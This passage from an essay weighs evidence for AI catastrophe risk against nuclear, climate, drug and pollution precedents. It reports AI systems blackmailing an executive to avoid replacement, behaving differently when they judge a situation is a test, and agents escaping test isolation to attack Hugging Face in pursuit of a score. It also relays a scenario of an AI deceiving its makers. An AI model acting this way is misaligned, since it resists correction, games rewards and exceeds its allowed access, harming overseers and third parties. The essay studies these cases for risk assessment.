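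Warnings need more similarity than she allows. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken control of the dangerous parts of nuclear technology worldwide. The Soviet Union refused and, according to one study in the review, saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. This failure is a warning for AI only if its cause is still present. It probably is, because governments resent a rival's permanent lead whether it comes from nuclear weapons or AI chips, and Beijing reacted to Amodei's call for pacing with much the same suspicion. Lessons about how governments behave should apply to a new technology better than lessons about uranium do. Panda makes a similar point about organisations, attributing the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban crisis, less to the bomb itself than to misperception, poor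 communication and bad incentives, all of which an AI company can have too.

The Baruch Plan also shows how history can widen the range of options people consider. Serious people proposed that states give up control of their most powerful technology, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd merely because it is radical. But the plan failed, and the fact that it was proposed is not evidence that an AI version would work.

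Hatz's method also favours her conclusion. She included only works that were written to draw AI lessons from the nuclear field and that made recommendations, and she left out discussions of the analogy that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory. A work whose only conclusion was that nuclear history holds no lessons for AI would probably have been excluded. The 43 works therefore show how researchers used the comparison, but not how often someone looked for a useful lesson and found none.

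## What evidence the catastrophe scenarios rest on

Without comparisons to other catastrophes, people still have to decide how much to fear from AI with no record of the worst outcomes. Older fields faced the same problem. Physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere before anyone had exploded one, and engineers had to estimate how often reactors would melt down when no ordinary American power plant had suffered a meltdown. Their methods and mistakes give a standard for judging the evidence about AI.

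### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller warned the physicists planning the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat the air around it, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

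The best-known analysis is a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that energy as radiation, since the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was only about 1.6, but it occurred at a temperature that no bomb then planned could have produced in enough air. They still wanted further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

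The report is good evidence because it sets a limit on the danger using physics that others can check, but it gives no odds. The odds people usually quote come from Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

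### The chance that the calculation is wrong

In March 1954 scientists from Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out reactions in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test to show that experts can overlook something important even in a hard science when the stakes are high.

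They express the problem as a formula, in which X is the catastrophe, A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given that":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances adds one in a million to the risk, compared with about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound. The true risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the analysts refined their work and got one in a trillion, the true risk would barely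 change.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which estimated the risk of one Earth-destroying scenario at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed and repaired a gap in the reasoning.

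A second, independent argument strengthens a safety case because both arguments would have to fail for the case to fail. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments in sequence: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and that if neither were true, stars that still exist would already have been destroyed.

The formula matters for AI mainly when somebody claims that a risk is tiny. If a company calculated that its model had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping, a regulator should care more about the chance of a mistake in the calculation than about the figure. The formula does not support an estimate of 5 percent, because an error in the reasoning behind that estimate could as easily make it too high as too low.

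### The Rasmussen report

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to persuade the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. In 1972 it put Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, in charge of calculating the odds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the work and published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team used event trees, which follow a mishap through each safety system that might work or fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Analysts calculate the cooling failure rate with a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They then add up the frequencies of all the routes.

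The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people, so its executive summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed Rasmussen's reactor safety study. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's own historian, recounts that the committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones". Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, that his committee had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure he had greatly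 understated the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study, agreed that he had understated the uncertainty. It argued that his range was 13 times too narrow and that his average was probably 12 times too pessimistic.

The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as major sources of danger, so the accident restored its reputation. Event trees turned out to be much more useful for showing engineers how a plant might fail than for giving the public estimates of how often failures would occur.

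### RCP8.5 and business as usual

Climate scientists can calculate how the planet responds to carbon dioxide but not how much people will emit, so they choose several emission paths and work out the climate for each. RCP8.5, the highest of four paths adopted around 2011, is named for the extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumes a large population, slow technical progress and no climate policy, and it leads to nearly 5 degrees of warming.

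RCP8.5 came with no estimate of its probability, but many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. Its creators had encouraged this by calling it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. In *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than can ever be mined, according to some estimates. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 degrees of warming. They accepted RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case for scientists to study, but wanted scientists to stop presenting it as the likely outcome.

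Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later that year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of RCP8.5, and that the scenario remained useful for planning to mid-century. Others point out that thawing soils could release carbon that the emission paths leave out. In 2021 the IPCC sided mostly with the critics and described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

The dispute over climate scenarios was about how people would behave, and the physics held up well. Hausfather and others checked 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 and found that 14 matched the measurements after accounting for actual emissions. AI scenarios combine guesses about technology with guesses about people, and neither kind of guess has a comparable record.

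### What experts guess

When researchers have no model, they can ask experts. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and the median was 10 percent when the question was worded differently. About 15 percent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

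In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, tried to change one another's minds, but few changed their forecasts much. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

In 2025 the institute checked the participants' shorter-term forecasts, which might help show which group to trust on extinction. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which counts against assuming that their lower extinction estimate is more reliable. But predicting what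 AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill everyone, and the institute found no clear link between how accurately participants predicted AI progress and how much they worried about extinction.

Climate scientists poll experts too, for instance about how fast the Antarctic ice will melt, but satellites also measure the ice loss every month.

### What tests of models measure

Capability tests are the closest thing AI has to the failure rates in a fault tree. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This shows how quickly models are gaining the ability to work alone, which most catastrophe scenarios require. Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026.

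Other tests look for harmful behaviour. In a June 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they would learn that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result shows what the model could do under pressure but is a poor guide to how often it would blackmail someone in a real office.

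When Anthropic asked the same model to consider whether the situation was a test, it used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was not. Reactor engineers never had this problem, because a valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. AI researchers can estimate how often a model misbehaves in one setting, but unlike reactor engineers, they have no agreed list of the further failures that would turn misbehaviour into a catastrophe.

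### AI 2027

Scenario writers try to supply the missing steps. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including Eli Lifland. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month:

1. OpenBrain builds AI agents and uses them for its own research, which speeds up its work on better algorithms by half in early 2026.
2. China steals the weights of a more advanced model in early 2027, and American leaders become unwilling to slow down.
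3. AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers by September, as each generation helps to design the next.
4. The September model has learned to look obedient without sharing its makers' goals, and OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that it is deceiving them.
5. A small committee decides what to do. In one ending it races on, and the AI eventually kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other it slows down and builds safer systems, which leave a few people with enormous power.

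Unlike RCP8.5, AI 2027 was meant as a best guess at what might happen, though it acknowledged that events could well take longer. Its dates and numbers let readers check the early part. A self-assessment in February 2026 found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the measures that could be quantified, while most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on track. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best coding agent would solve 85 percent of a standard set of problems by mid-2025, and the real figure was about 75 percent.

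At 65 percent of the pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive in early 2028. That is a modest delay for such a bold prediction, but the estimate assumes a constant pace, which Amodei's account of the summer calls into question. The grading also tests only the earliest predictions. A forecaster who is right about programming scores can still be wrong about whether a model will deceive its makers or could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

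Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less probable, though the vividness can make it seem more likely than it is. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time. This is not the total risk, because other sequences of events might lead to the same outcome.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some of the steps in the catastrophe scenarios have now happened in a limited form. About a week after the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity test and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world.

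OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and in August METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This makes the episode less mysterious than some accounts suggest, because training rewards a model for scoring well. These agents pursued a score by means that nobody had approved, which did not require them to hate anyone or want power for its own sake.

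Amodei instead describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within a year, a swarm just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

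That forecast holds only if hacking ability keeps growing fast, companies fix neither the misbehaviour nor the poor isolation of their tests, and everyone else's defences do not improve enough. The incident is mostly evidence about the second condition. Amodei argues that it was more than one company's failure, because milder incidents happened elsewhere. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the hacks of 2026 show an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He considers the answer irrelevant to his own point, but it matters a great deal to the forecast because negligence is easier to correct.

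Since 1979 the NRC has studied near misses at nuclear power plants by calculating how likely each was to have ended in a meltdown, given the safeguards that still worked. The Lewis committee had urged it to study such events. Nobody can yet do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody knows which safeguards would have had to fail for something much worse to happen, or how reliable they were.

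### The dispute over numbers

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in a 2023 interview that after about twenty years of serious discussion, he could not find a model of how AI would end the world. People worried about Covid or the climate had published models that others could criticise and test against data, and he wanted the same for AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, much like a single route through an event tree. It gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

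| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build advanced AI that plans and acts by 2070 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They disempower almost all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
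| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimated about 1.6 percent, but argued that a single average is misleading when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. These models only partly meet Cowen's request. A critic can see which step to attack, but Rasmussen could look up how often pumps fail, whereas Carlsmith had to use his own judgement at every step, and no data can yet show whether 40 percent was right.

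In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It describes three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and the physics of the explosion. No such theory covers technical progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

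A forecaster's good track record is almost no evidence that their estimates for very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk at least ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably.

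*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in its boosters might fail in cold weather. They had only expert judgement, not large statistical trials, but NASA had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It answers the objection that this would let any sufficiently terrifying story stop anything by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

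That last reply relies on the claimed probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The *Challenger* engineers also had more evidence, because they had inspected seals from earlier flights and found the worst damage after the coldest launch. Blackmail in a contrived test and an attack on a real company provide similar evidence for some steps towards an AI catastrophe, but not for the final ones.

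Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a prediction about something unprecedented. A reader who replied to their essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to treat both sides equally. They think a government that limits people's freedom must justify it with reasons the public can examine, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Bengio and colleagues put that burden on the developer. More data would narrow the range of estimates, but it would not settle who bears the burden of proof.

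Both camps accept some forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of predicting milestones such as economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Lifland, who wants a pause, concedes that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement calls given current risk assessment, but would still rather governments made them than companies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that the research needed for mature assessments could take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough safety rules early, admit that they are rough, and revise them often, much as they do with their products.

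### What an assessment panel can say

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. They review published research and sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They make no policy recommendations.

The report is most definite about what has already happened. For example, it says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, it concludes that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release might miss dangerous abilities.

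It gives no probability of losing control of AI and describes experts as deeply divided over the risk. The IPCC can call an outcome "very likely", which it defines as at least a 90 percent chance, because measurements, climate history and models built by separate teams all bear on the same question. An assessment panel cannot create agreement that the underlying research lacks, but it can stop a government from mistaking one company's tests or one author's scenario for the view of the whole field.

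Its other weakness is timing. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment, which is fast enough for climate change because the planet warms by only about a quarter of a degree per decade. Bengio's team found even a yearly report too slow for AI and issued two interim updates in the autumn of 2025. The 2026 edition still came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not cover it.

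## What caution cost and saved in earlier technologies

Since nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, people on both sides argue from what happened when governments were careful or careless with earlier technologies. Advocates of speed say that fear of nuclear power has led to millions of deaths, while advocates of caution point to leaded petrol and asbestos as examples of carelessness. Any such claim depends on what would have happened if people had decided differently, which researchers have to estimate.

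### Deaths that reactors prevented

The best-known estimate for nuclear power is that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. It comes from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), by Kharecha and Hansen, climate scientists at NASA and Columbia University. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have produced the same electricity, and multiplied the amount by the deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly through air pollution. They used about 29 deaths for coal in most countries, 77 for coal in China, 3 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power.

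The true rate for coal could be four times lower or higher, so the total could be anywhere from under half a million to 7.5 million or more, the upper estimate in World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*. The rate also comes from European data. It implies that replacing America's reactors with coal plants would have killed about 22,000 people in 2005, whereas a National Research Council study cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* put the figure only in the thousands.

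The estimate also depends heavily on which fuel would have replaced the reactors. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced about 95 percent of the nuclear power. If gas had replaced all of it, their estimate of deaths prevented would be about a tenth as large. Benjamin Sovacool and other critics accused them of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels and of picking the worst figures for coal. Kharecha and Hansen deny both charges in their *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013). Their estimate also leaves out non-fatal illness and climate change, which would make coal look worse. They estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused 4,900, and they suspect that the second figure is far too high.

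Their figure measures only the good that existing reactors did, so it leaves out the people who died because caution kept others from being built. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) makes a preliminary estimate of that loss by comparing the plants that countries built after the 1986 Chernobyl accident with the earlier trend. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the paper estimates that 389 plants went unbuilt, almost all in democracies, and that democracies lost more than 318 million years of life as a result, 141 million of them in the United States. But American utilities placed their last orders for reactors in 1978, and the plants that opened in the early 1980s had been decided on a decade before. Part of the shortfall that the paper attributes to Chernobyl therefore probably had earlier causes.

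### Closing reactors in Germany and Japan

The cost of closing a working reactor is easier to estimate than the cost of never building one, because researchers know what the plant was producing. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) studied the closures that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. It used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data from German power stations, to predict what each station would have done if the reactors had kept running. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even when the analysis allowed for faster investment in renewables.

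Advocates of speed often quote the 2019 working paper, where the estimated cost was about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of that came from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version, the estimate is €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Twelve billion dollars was worth nearly €11 billion in 2019, so even the top of the new range is about a quarter lower.

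"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about 21.5 trillion yen, or some €175 billion. The phase-out costs €3 to €8 billion a year, so it would pay for itself only if it prevented an accident that expensive every 20 to 60 years. At the world's historical rate of one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, the eight reactors Germany closed in 2011 would have a meltdown about every 500 years.

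Two other estimates of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out differ about fourfold. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the policy, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from the campaign group WePlanet, claims 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. The difference comes from how much pollution the reactors would have prevented, and over what period, since both estimates work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes.

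Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how this affected heating. Imported fossil fuels raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and much less elsewhere, so the economists could separate the effect of price from that of weather. Households used about 3 percent less electricity for every 10 percent rise in price. In freezing weather, more people died where prices had risen more. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population.

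In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists wrote that the shutdown had probably done more harm than good. They compared its toll with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The 1,280 deaths they measured are slightly fewer than that total of 1,362. The shutdown's toll is higher only if the big-city result holds for the whole country, which would mean more than 4,500 deaths. It may not hold, because people outside the big cities may heat their homes differently. But the evacuation was also a precaution, so someone counting the deaths caused by caution could add its deaths to those of the shutdown. The economists also left out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

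### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

When a reader asked Robin Hanson which big changes opponents had blocked indefinitely, he called nuclear energy "the classic example". Another reader pointed out that the United States has 94 operating reactors and France 57, and Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger. That is true, but regulators were only one of the reasons countries did not reach it.

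Nuclear costs began to rise early. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that the price of an American nuclear plant rose by 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percent. The rest came from more expensive loans, longer schedules, changing safety requirements and allowances for further changes.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined fifty years of American data and found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although costs normally fall with practice. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* explains that safety rules could account for only some of the excess. Builders also managed their sites badly, and some tasks on recent projects took up to 13 times as long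 as the industry had expected.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster building, draws a different conclusion from the same research. It notes that indirect costs, such as engineers and managers, caused 72 percent of the cost increase among plants built between 1976 and 1988, and argues that companies needed these people because regulation had become so burdensome. But the breakdown shows only what companies spent money on, not whether they hired an engineer to satisfy an inspector or to correct a bad drawing.

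The high interest rates of the time also made regulatory delays ruinous. An inspector who ordered a change halfway through construction delayed the project. With interest at 10 percent, a two-year delay adds 21 percent to whatever a utility has already spent.

Meanwhile, utilities had less reason to build because growth in American electricity use slowed from about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis to less than 3 percent a year over the following decade. They cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including those ordered after 1973, and many coal plants.

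The experience of other countries is the best evidence that policy mattered. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the American cost increase was never inevitable, because several other countries avoided it. South Korea, for example, kept building similar reactors and brought its costs down. Some of the opposition to nuclear power also had little to do with safety. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil-fuel interests to members of Congress became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say what percentage is due to regulation, but an estimate that attributes every unbuilt reactor to caution is certainly too high.

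### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and many doctors recommended it for morning sickness. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had caused severe defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. Around 5,000 of these babies were in West Germany. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population but counted only 17 cases, because Frances Kelsey of the FDA had held up approval. If American women had taken thalidomide as freely as German women did, it might well have injured more than 10,000 children in the United States.

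Congress responded in October 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe, and Kelsey had used that older rule to stop thalidomide. Her success is a good argument for safety testing, but not evidence that the new requirement did more good than harm.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that cost in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the market to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones, and found little offsetting savings from fewer useless drugs. He concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on medicines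 each year, or $250 to $500 million.

However, the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the 1962 law, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law for most of the decade. The law probably harmed innovation, but much of the decline would have happened anyway. Counting drugs also gives a minor variant of an old pill as much weight as a breakthrough.

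A more recent study suggests that a regulator can be too strict about drugs for some diseases and too lenient about drugs for others. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how much risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept for each of 25 deadly diseases. The usual limit for a trial is 2.5 percent. A stricter limit protects patients from useless drugs and their side effects, but it also means rejecting more drugs that work. They weighed these two errors by how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than current practice. The calculation assumes that companies would keep testing the same drugs, though a looser limit might encourage them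 to submit weaker ones.

### Golden Rice

In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries where people eat little besides rice. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because approval of the crop was delayed. They also calculated that the delay was justified only if the Indian government valued the crop's drawbacks at $199 million a year or more.

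Their estimate assumes that farmers could have grown Golden Rice from about 2002. The original plants contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and researchers did not announce a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover object that breeders then struggled for years to breed the new trait into high-yielding varieties, and that activists were not the main cause of the delay. Meanwhile, vitamin capsules reached many of the children the rice was meant to help.

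Supporters of Golden Rice reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding, which is plausible. The crop was certainly ready by July 2021, when the Philippines approved it for commercial growing, but a Philippine court halted cultivation in April 2024. The harm from these later delays is easier to attribute to caution, but that doesn't justify attributing all 1.4 million lost life-years to it.

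### Leaded petrol, asbestos and the ozone layer

In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In January 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research, and the industry paid for and controlled most of it over the next forty years.

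Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. Another team calculated in 2011 that removing lead from petrol prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, though that number is less certain because the team applied evidence from rich countries to poor ones. Refiners had alternatives to lead from the beginning, including ethanol, which also stops engine knocking but which nobody could patent.

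British factory inspectors reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. By 1965, scientists had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but had not proved it. A Dutch study, included in a 2001 European Environment Agency report on late responses to warnings, estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 of some 53,000 expected deaths and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. A complete account would also count the fires that asbestos prevented.

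Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators and later went into spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica, and manufacturers switched to pumps and other gases at little cost. The Montreal Protocol later extended the controls to other uses and countries.

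The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that controls on ozone-depleting chemicals will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those people have yet to be born, and the estimate assumes that they would not have cut back on sunbathing as the ozone disappeared. But the case for the controls does not depend on this estimate. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put their worldwide cost at $235 billion up to 2060, and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials alone at $459 billion.

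### Counting all the decisions

People could go on exchanging such examples forever, because each side remembers a different kind of mistake.

| | Governments restricted it | Governments allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The product did more harm than good | CFCs; thalidomide in the United States | Leaded petrol; asbestos; thalidomide in West Germany |
| The product did more good than harm | Working reactors in Germany; some delayed medicines | Most vaccines, aircraft and household appliances |

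Advocates of speed cite good products that were restricted, while advocates of caution cite harmful ones that governments allowed. Both neglect the decisions that turned out well. Few people write histories of dangerous drugs that failed their trials, or of safe kitchen appliances that were allowed on sale. One of Hanson's readers argued that this distorts the record, because opponents of a change usually win when they are right, and the change never happens. Most of the changes people can look back on are ones whose opponents lost, which helps explain why most of them look beneficial.

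A fair count would start from a complete list of decisions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. For each one, researchers would estimate the harms and benefits in a common unit, including the effects of what people used instead. The choice of unit matters because an old person who dies in a cold house may lose a few years of life, while a baby harmed by thalidomide may lose seventy.

Among earlier technologies, American medicines come closest to having a record of regulators' delays and missed dangers. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined all 302 applications for new kinds of drug between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half at the first attempt and another 71 later, after a typical delay of 435 days. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Nearly a third later needed a serious safety warning, but companies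 withdrew only three. These figures measure how often the agency delayed a drug it eventually approved and how often it missed a danger, but not how many patients died waiting or how many the delays protected.

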